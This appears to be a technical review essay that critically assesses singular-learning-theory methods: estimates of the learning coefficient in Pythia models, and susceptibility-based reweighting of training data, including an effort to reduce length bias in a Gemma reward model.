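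If a component has three directions, with s = 100, 1 and 0.01, they contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005 to q, for a total of 0.75. Each steep direction adds almost half, and each flat one almost nothing. Making τ a hundred times higher raises q to 1.245. As τ grows further, q approaches 1.5, which is half the number of directions.

When every s is small, q is approximately half the sum of the s values, which depends on the Fisher trace (the sum of all the curvatures). The count and the trace can change by very different amounts. In the example, doubling the steepest curvature nearly doubles the trace but raises q only from 0.750 to 0.752.

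### Sampling too far, or sampling only the prior

Researchers usually estimate λ with SGLD, which includes a spring-like term meant to keep the weights near their trained values. Ji and colleagues ran 48 chains with standard settings, on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints. They counted a change as local if, among other limits, it altered the average divergence by no more than 0.02 and accuracy by no more than two percentage points. All 48 chains ended outside the local region. The weights had typically moved by three to seven times their usual size, depending on the step size. Most of the estimates were negative because the sampler had also fine-tuned the model on the test strings.

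A stiffer spring does not solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their usual size takes a stiffness of roughly 700,000, compared with the standard 100. At that stiffness, the loss has almost no effect on where the weights go, so the sampler returns the prior whatever the model has learned.

An earlier sweep used a much weaker spring. For the full model at the end of training, this raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the sampler had removed almost all of the model's ability to predict them.

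One could raise τ along with the stiffness, so that the loss still matters. The team tried high values of τ with a more careful sampler on seven components, but the chains often failed to converge. Better samplers may help. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared sampling methods on deep linear networks, where the exact coefficients are known, and found the most accurate were those that adapt the step size to each weight. The same check is impossible in a large transformer because its exact coefficients are unknown.

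For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues drew random changes directly instead of using SGLD, and kept those that fell inside the region. They used a separate numerical method to calculate the curvatures of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, then put these curvatures into the formula to get the counts at high τ.

### Did geometry and causal effect change together?

The team measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They then used a partial rank correlation to compare changes in this effect between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the geometry. This statistic, which runs from −1 to 1, compares the order of two sets of numbers after allowing for other influences, here the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

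For the Fisher trace, the median correlation over all components was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of them. In a subset of 33 components, the result was the same on new strings. But each component's trace followed the median component's causal effect almost as closely as its own:

| Measure | Own causal effect | Median component's effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
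|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count at high τ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Most of the trace's agreement with causal effect therefore comes from a trend shared across the model, partly because a component's trace also depends on the weights before and after it. In the subset of 33 components, the traces rose late in training mainly because the components' inputs had changed. Changes in the components' own weights alone would typically have lowered the traces.

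The count is more specific to each component, but it largely fails to reflect the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence mostly along directions that are already constrained, like the steepest direction in the example. The count also keeps growing as τ increases, about fourfold for each tenfold increase at the highest values shown in the table's source data, and even faster beyond them. The theory defines λ as the limit of this process, so the study measures how many directions are constrained at a chosen resolution, not λ itself.

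Gain Fisher measures how sharply the predictions change when the team makes a component's whole output slightly stronger or weaker. Its correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because weakening an output slightly is a small version of removing it. The measure is still useful because, unlike removal, it doesn't require choosing what to put in the output's place.

The team also ranked the components at the final checkpoint, using a sampler that stayed near the trained weights. The correlation between estimated λ and causal effect was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text. When they gave every weight the same amount of noise, instead of scaling the noise to each weight's usual size, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The true λ doesn't depend on the weights' units, so the estimates' sensitivity to how the noise is scaled is another sign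 that they are not λ.

### Pairs and groups of components

Removing components one at a time can fail to reveal a function that several components share. Suppose an output equals a + b − ab, and a and b are both 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0.

The eight heads in Pythia's first layer behave somewhat like this. At step 32,000, removing all eight together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03).

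Ji and colleagues therefore also measured how much a small change to one component alters the network's response to another. For 43 pairs in the circuit and 43 similar pairs chosen at random, they compared this measurement with the part of each pair's joint effect that the individual effects don't explain. The median correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 for the circuit pairs on three new sets of strings, and about 0.05 for the random pairs. The difference was consistent, but the correlation is too weak to identify which components work together. Most of the circuit pairs consisted of two first-layer heads, so there is less evidence about connections between stages.

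### What did the learning coefficient add to curvature?

In principle, λ can reveal structure that curvature cannot. In the example of a + b − ab, changing a and b by small amounts u and v gives a squared error of u²v². All the curvatures at the minimum are zero, so the Fisher matrix is zero, but λ is 1/2.

In Pythia-1B, the team found very little of this kind inside the region where predictions are preserved. For small changes to the weights, the average divergence differed from the Fisher approximation by about 0.04%, and the team calculated that fourth-order terms typically change the count by 0.03%. Part of this agreement follows from the choice of a small region, since most smooth functions look quadratic close to a minimum. Still, the agreement means that the local estimate was, in practice, a summary of Fisher information. The formula for the count dates from at least 1992, when David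 MacKay used twice its value as a network's effective number of well-determined parameters.

The fourth-order terms correlated with the estimates from the SGLD chains that had wandered far away, but they rose and fell together across the model and did not indicate a component's role. The measurements of pairs were more successful in going beyond the Fisher matrix, but they are not learning coefficients. Singular learning theory gave the team a reason to examine all these quantities together, while ordinary curvature accounted for most of the agreement with the circuit.

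### Does λ predict how far a model can be compressed?

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, and the sampling problem could also affect their estimates. They proved that, under certain conditions, λ log n is the main part of the extra length needed to describe n data points with a model when the true distribution is unknown. If good parameter settings take up a large volume, one of them can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits.

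They argued less formally that a similar rule should apply to quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. For a model with d parameters and a tolerated rise in loss of ε, the number of bits needed per weight should be about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

To test this, they found the smallest number of allowed values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values. Within each model, a straight line fitted this relationship over a range of checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

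The formula itself fits less well. In the introduction, Urdshals and colleagues describe the straight line as a relationship between λ and bits, but in the results section they describe one between λ and the number of allowed values, whose logarithm gives the bits. Their estimates of λ were also only in the hundreds. With λ = 500 and a billion parameters, the formula gives about half a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight to one of just three values takes 1.6 bits. They call such low estimates unrealistic and compare them only within a model.

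In most of the models, λ rose smoothly throughout the checkpoints used in those comparisons, and plotting the number of allowed values against training time instead of λ gave similar curves. The number of training steps might therefore predict compressibility about as well as λ does. Other forms of compression gave weaker support for a link with λ. When the team simplified the weight matrices, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training although λ kept rising, and the results of removing attention heads were too erratic to compare with λ.

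The objection from Pythia-1B does not apply directly to the work of Urdshals and colleagues, because they used a spring three times as stiff, a different temperature and a sampler that adapts its steps to each weight. How far their weights moved depends on that adaptation. Without it, their settings for the one-billion-parameter model would move each weight by about 0.045, which is nearly twice the typical weight size implied by the other team's figures and would be well outside the region where predictions are preserved.

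Even if their sampler did go that far, the correlation with compressibility could be real. Rounding every weight until the loss rises by 0.5 is also a large disturbance, so a sampler that measures how much large random changes raise a model's loss might also predict how much rounding raises it. The result would then support SGLD as a test of robustness, but would not show that it measures λ.

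## Changing training data to change what a model learns

Most studies of λ described networks that were already trained. A related quantity, the susceptibility, predicts how a network would respond to a change in its training data, so researchers can test the prediction by changing the data and retraining. Murfet and his collaborators first applied it to a 3-million-parameter language model and have since used it to retrain a 9-billion-parameter reward model.

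### Why the response is a covariance

Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on a network's weights w, such as its loss on a benchmark. The posterior average ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ(w) over all settings of the weights, each with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−nL(w)/T), where L is the training loss, n the number of examples and T the temperature. Replacing a small fraction h of the training data, for instance with copies of a single example, changes the loss to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old.

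Before rescaling, this multiplies each setting's probability by exp(−nhΔL/T), which for small h is about 1 − nhΔL/T. The new average is therefore

[⟨φ⟩ − (nh/T)⟨φΔL⟩] / [1 − (nh/T)⟨ΔL⟩] ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − (nh/T)·(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive if they tend to be high together. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which ⟨φ⟩ changes with h, divided by n/T:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

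The right-hand side involves only the original posterior, so researchers can sample the weights once, record the losses, and calculate the response to any small change in the data without retraining.

Suppose a model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one answer to the other. Here are made-up losses for four samples from its posterior:

| Loss on | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
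|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions where the longer answer is right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Test questions where the shorter answer is right | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Training pair A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Training pair B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Training pair C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Training pair D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The average training loss is 0.5 in every sample, so ΔL for pair A is −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The loss in the second row differs from its average by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The product of the two numbers in each sample averages −0.01, so χ is 0.01. Giving pair A more weight should therefore make the model worse at questions where the shorter answer is right. If copies of A replace a quarter of the data at temperature 1, nh/T is 1 and the formula predicts that the average loss will rise by 0.010. The exact calculation gives the same rise, from 1.000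 to 1.010.

### Sorting heads by how they respond

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated susceptibilities for the two-layer transformer whose induction and multigram heads earlier work had identified. For each of the transformer's 16 heads, φ was the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. The average of φ is proportional to the estimate of the head's λ, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that λ changes as the data shift.

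The team sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, such as code and legal documents. They estimated how each head would respond if the network saw each token more often in the same context. The estimates form a response matrix, with one entry for each pair of token and head. After the team subtracts each head's average, a negative entry means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict that token. A positive entry suggests that the head hinders the prediction.

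In a principal component analysis of each layer's matrix, the first direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads responded alike in this direction, which mostly distinguished the starts of words from their endings. The second direction accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven, which include the multigram heads. In the text, it distinguished repeated sequences from word endings. The second direction also distinguished the induction circuit in all four independently trained networks.

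The analysis recovered this grouping without information about what the heads do. But the team already knew which grouping to look for. In a network with unknown circuits, researchers could easily dismiss a direction that explains 0.4% of the variation. The third direction was less clear. Three of the five heads on one side of it were known to predict closing brackets.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to those with the most similar responses, and found 510 clusters with few links to other tokens. One contained opening brackets in function calls such as f(x), and another contained opening brackets before multiple-choice options such as (a). A third grouped "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The model's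 responses to these tokens thus reflect their role in the text more than their spelling.

The team checked the clusters against features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M. For 259 of the 510 clusters (51%), they found a feature that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on other clusters. Gordon and colleagues warn against giving this match rate much weight. Several features usually describe a token at once, but each token belongs to at most one cluster, and the features came from a different model.

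The clusters also held together when the team recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the team searched for clusters directly in larger models, it found only 241 to 358. The lower count may reflect noisier estimates, since larger models presumably distinguish at least as many patterns.

### Running the calculation backwards

Patterning starts from a desired change in the model and works out which change in the data should produce it. In the small example, the response matrix is:

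| Test questions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer right | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shorter answer right | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the model relies too much on length, and the goal is to raise the first loss by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01. Many reweightings would do this, and the pseudo-inverse of the matrix gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weight changes. It reduces the weight of A from 1 to 0.5 and raises that of C to 1.5. B and D keep their weights because each moves both losses in the same direction. With these weights, an exact calculation at temperature 1 gives the intended changes in loss to three decimal places.

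The method has two limits. If the data only weakly affect the chosen quantity, the formula gives a very large reweighting, for which the small-change approximation may fail. If no reweighting affects the quantity, the method cannot produce the desired change.

In January 2026, Wang and Murfet tested patterning on the induction circuit of the same 3-million-parameter model. They used the second main direction of the response matrix to flag tokens, many of which were parts of rare technical terms that had already appeared in the text. They then multiplied the flagged tokens' usual weight in the loss by zero, one, two or four, and trained four networks at each setting.

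Induction heads hardly formed with a weight of zero. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Normally trained networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of four often had three.

This experiment shows that the flagged tokens drive the circuit's growth, which the response matrix alone could not establish. But anyone who knows that induction heads continue repeated sequences could flag repetitions with a short program, so the method would be more valuable for a circuit whose purpose nobody knew.

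### Choosing between two bracket rules

Wang and Murfet's other experiment used λ to influence which of two rules a network learns. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that compares counts accepts them.

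Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. The pair measured how each training string affects λ for networks that had learned each rule, and looked for strings with very different effects on the two. They found two types. "Almost nested" strings are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, and should raise λ for the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one type, tend to close brackets before opening them, and should raise λ for the counting rule. Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the training data doesn't reveal which rule is intended.

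The pair generated more strings of each type and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With the extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. If every network followed one rule perfectly, the other two averages would mean that about 31 and 50 networks out of 100 followed the nesting rule, but some networks scored in between.

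Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but the measurements of λ supported only one of the explanations. The "almost nested" strings raised λ for networks that check nesting and left it nearly unchanged for those that count. The "almost equal" strings were expected to raise λ for counting networks, but they lowered it for all the networks. The shift was still towards nesting because λ fell most for the networks that check nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes small changes.

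A teacher might have chosen the "almost nested" strings without any theory, because they look well organised until the end and contain too many closing brackets. The "almost equal" strings are a less obvious choice for encouraging nesting.

### A reward model that prefers long answers

Developers often train chatbots to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model assigns a choice the probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the chosen and rejected answers and σ is the sigmoid function. In open datasets of such choices, people chose the longer answer 56 to 63% of the time. Reward models exaggerate this preference, and chatbots trained with them learn to write longer answers to raise their scores.

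In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained it on 74,508 preference pairs from Skywork, a public collection. They measured bias with RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

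The team first trained the model normally, then sampled weights near the result to estimate how each training pair affected the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. They aimed to change the three losses in proportions of 2, −1 and −2, which meant deliberately making the model worse at Easy comparisons. They used the pseudo-inverse to compute a weight for each training pair, then retrained from the original Gemma model with these weights. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value.

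A second version had fifteen targets. For each of the five types of prompt, it aimed to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss and keep the Normal loss fixed. Safety prompts counted as two types, those a model should refuse and those it should answer. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is another benchmark, with different prompts.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
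|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model depended much less on style. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and accuracy on Normal comparisons fell slightly, so the model did not get better at recognising correct answers. Hard accuracy rose from 30% to 66% in chat and from 21% to 35% in mathematics, but stayed at 29% in code. The fifteen-target version improved overall accuracy a little but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

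The team scored the model on the same benchmark items it used to set the target. The model never trained on these items, and they affected training only through three or fifteen average losses, so it probably did not memorise answers. But the team also chose the target and the strength of the reweighting by trying several options and checking the results on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes RewardBench 2 a validation set rather than an untouched test. They could have set the weights using half of RM-Bench and scored the model on the other half.

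### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

The three-target version sharply reduced accuracy on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the correct response answers the question and the incorrect one refuses. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this type fell from 96% to 52%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that a reweighting method that penalises length would work against training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a brief refusal. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and the method had reversed the preference in 27% of them. Length explained about 60% of the reduction in their weights.

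The team then reset these weights to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts recovered to 83%, while the overall gain on Hard comparisons stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the damage. It also shows a practical advantage of reweighting individual examples, since the team could inspect the ones responsible for a fault. The fifteen-target version largely avoided the problem without this repair.

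### Other models and other remedies

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, so the team tested whether other models could reuse the same weights. They compared the results with SteerRM, a method by Sun and colleagues that requires no retraining. SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder to identify formatting features and suppresses them while the reward model runs. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

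| Model | Hard, three targets | Hard, fifteen targets | RewardBench 2, three targets | RewardBench 2, fifteen targets | Hard, SteerRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | +10.2 | −1.4 | −4.3 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | +8.3 | −3.2 | −6.5 | +5.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | +6.7 | −2.2 | −4.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | +1.9 | −0.6 | −4.8 | +9.2 |

The weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the one they came from. A developer could therefore calculate them on a small model and use them on a large one. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weights capture something about the data themselves, but the weak result on Llama means they also depend on the model family or how it was trained.

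SteerRM's best result in its main configuration was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard, for a Llama-based reward model. That model lost 5.5 points on Easy and gained 1.6 overall, nearly the same changes as patterning produced with fifteen targets. With features chosen using samples from RM-Bench, SteerRM's best gain was 13.2 points. These comparisons involve different reward models, so they don't show that either method is better. In the table, patterning did better on Gemma 2 2B and SteerRM did better on Llama, although on Llama SteerRM had the advantage of using features from the model's own family.

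With more data, reward models can do far better than either. Some trained on tens of millions of preference pairs have reached 93.5% on Hard. Patterning mainly interests developers who can't collect data on that scale, or who want to correct a fault in the data they have.

### Would a simpler reweighting have worked?

A simpler alternative is to reduce the weight of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer. The team tried this once, with weights that depended only on the difference in word count. Hard accuracy rose to 72%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46% and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. They present this as evidence that patterning does more than penalise length. Patterning's weights also correlated only weakly with the difference in length (−0.23).

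But the length-only version was much too strong, and the team acknowledges not tuning it. If its effects scale in proportion to its strength, a version about 40% as strong would match patterning's gain on Hard in the same run. It would lose about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 14 and 1.5 for patterning. By this rough estimate, patterning is still better, but by much less than in the published comparison.

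The team did not report a comparison with ordinary influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted more. For a loss φ of interest and an example with loss ℓ, the influence is proportional to

−∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where H is the matrix of curvatures of the training loss. In a regular model with plenty of data, the posterior is approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix (T/n)H⁻¹. The covariance of φ and ℓ is then about (T/n)∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ, so the two methods agree up to a constant factor. Baker and colleagues describe a Bayesian form of influence function as a special case of susceptibility, in which φ is the loss on a test example. The reward-model study used average losses on test examples, so its susceptibilities are averages of such influence functions.

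The covariance can still contain information that the classical formula misses. If two losses both vary as u² for some weight u, their gradients vanish at u = 0, so the classical influence is zero, but the losses rise and fall together as u changes. Whether this matters in a large model depends on how far the sampler moves the weights.

In the 9-billion-parameter model, n/T was 300 and the spring that kept the weights near their trained values had a stiffness of 50,000. The spring therefore outweighed the loss in directions with a curvature below about 170, which probably includes most directions. If the effects of moving the weights in those directions are roughly linear, the covariance reduces to ∇φ · ∇ℓ divided by the stiffness. Calculating this product of gradients requires no posterior sampling, so it would be a natural baseline.

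### A comparison on physical data

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a smaller problem in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict the squares of 16-by-16 grids one at a time, from the bottom row up. To make the grids, they marked each square as occupied with probability h, then kept only the grids in which occupied squares formed a connected path from bottom to top, which physicists call percolation.

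At most squares, the model can do little better than predict that the square is occupied with probability h. So the team calculated the part of the susceptibility that comes from critical squares, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the squares the model has already seen. This part was larger for smaller h, which they took to mean that sparse grids are better for learning about paths. To check, they retrained the model on data biased towards sparse or dense grids. Models that saw more sparse grids learned to complete grids with tall connected clusters sooner, and those that saw more dense grids learned this later.

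The loss and the size of its gradient did not indicate this choice of data. The product of two gradients, one for grids with a given h and one for the critical squares, ranked the values of h consistently. But it changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths, and its curves for different h were closer together than those of the susceptibility. In this case the susceptibility gave a clearer signal, though the gradient product takes less compute and contained some of the same information.

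Hitchcock and colleagues' other experiment used a simulation of 64 particles colliding in a box. They calculated how the attention heads would respond to more training data with strong collision forces. This response, called the susceptibility, changed from positive to negative at about the time the model learned to predict collisions. However, the error on colliding particles fell at the same time and is much easier to measure. They tested only these two artificial systems and did not study how the results depend on the sampler's settings.

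### What singular learning theory contributes

The covariance formula holds for any posterior, whether the model is regular or singular. Its derivation does not use λ, and statisticians had published equivalent results by 1996, which Wang and colleagues cite. Singular learning theory's contribution is a proof by Elliott and Murfet that, under certain conditions, covariances under the posterior for a finite dataset approach those in the definition even when the model is singular. The proof assumes accurate samples from the posterior, which are hard to obtain in large models, as the work on Pythia-1B showed.

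The reward-model result is further from the theory because the intervention was so strong. With three targets, the formula predicted changes of about 2 in the Easy and Hard losses, roughly as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues say that at this strength the theory gives only the direction of the reweighting, and that its usefulness is an empirical finding.

λ played a larger part in the bracket experiment. The free energy formula gave a reason to expect that raising the λ of one rule would make networks learn the other, and this led the pair to the strings they added. In the reward-model study, the targets were ordinary benchmark losses, and nobody needed to estimate λ. Its gains support the use of posterior covariances to choose training data, but they provide little evidence for the parts of singular learning theory that distinguish it from ordinary Bayesian statistics.

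A fairer test would calculate weights for the same target from susceptibilities, classical influence functions, products of gradients and answer length. The researchers would tune the strength of each reweighting equally, then compare the retrained models on prompts not used to choose the weights.
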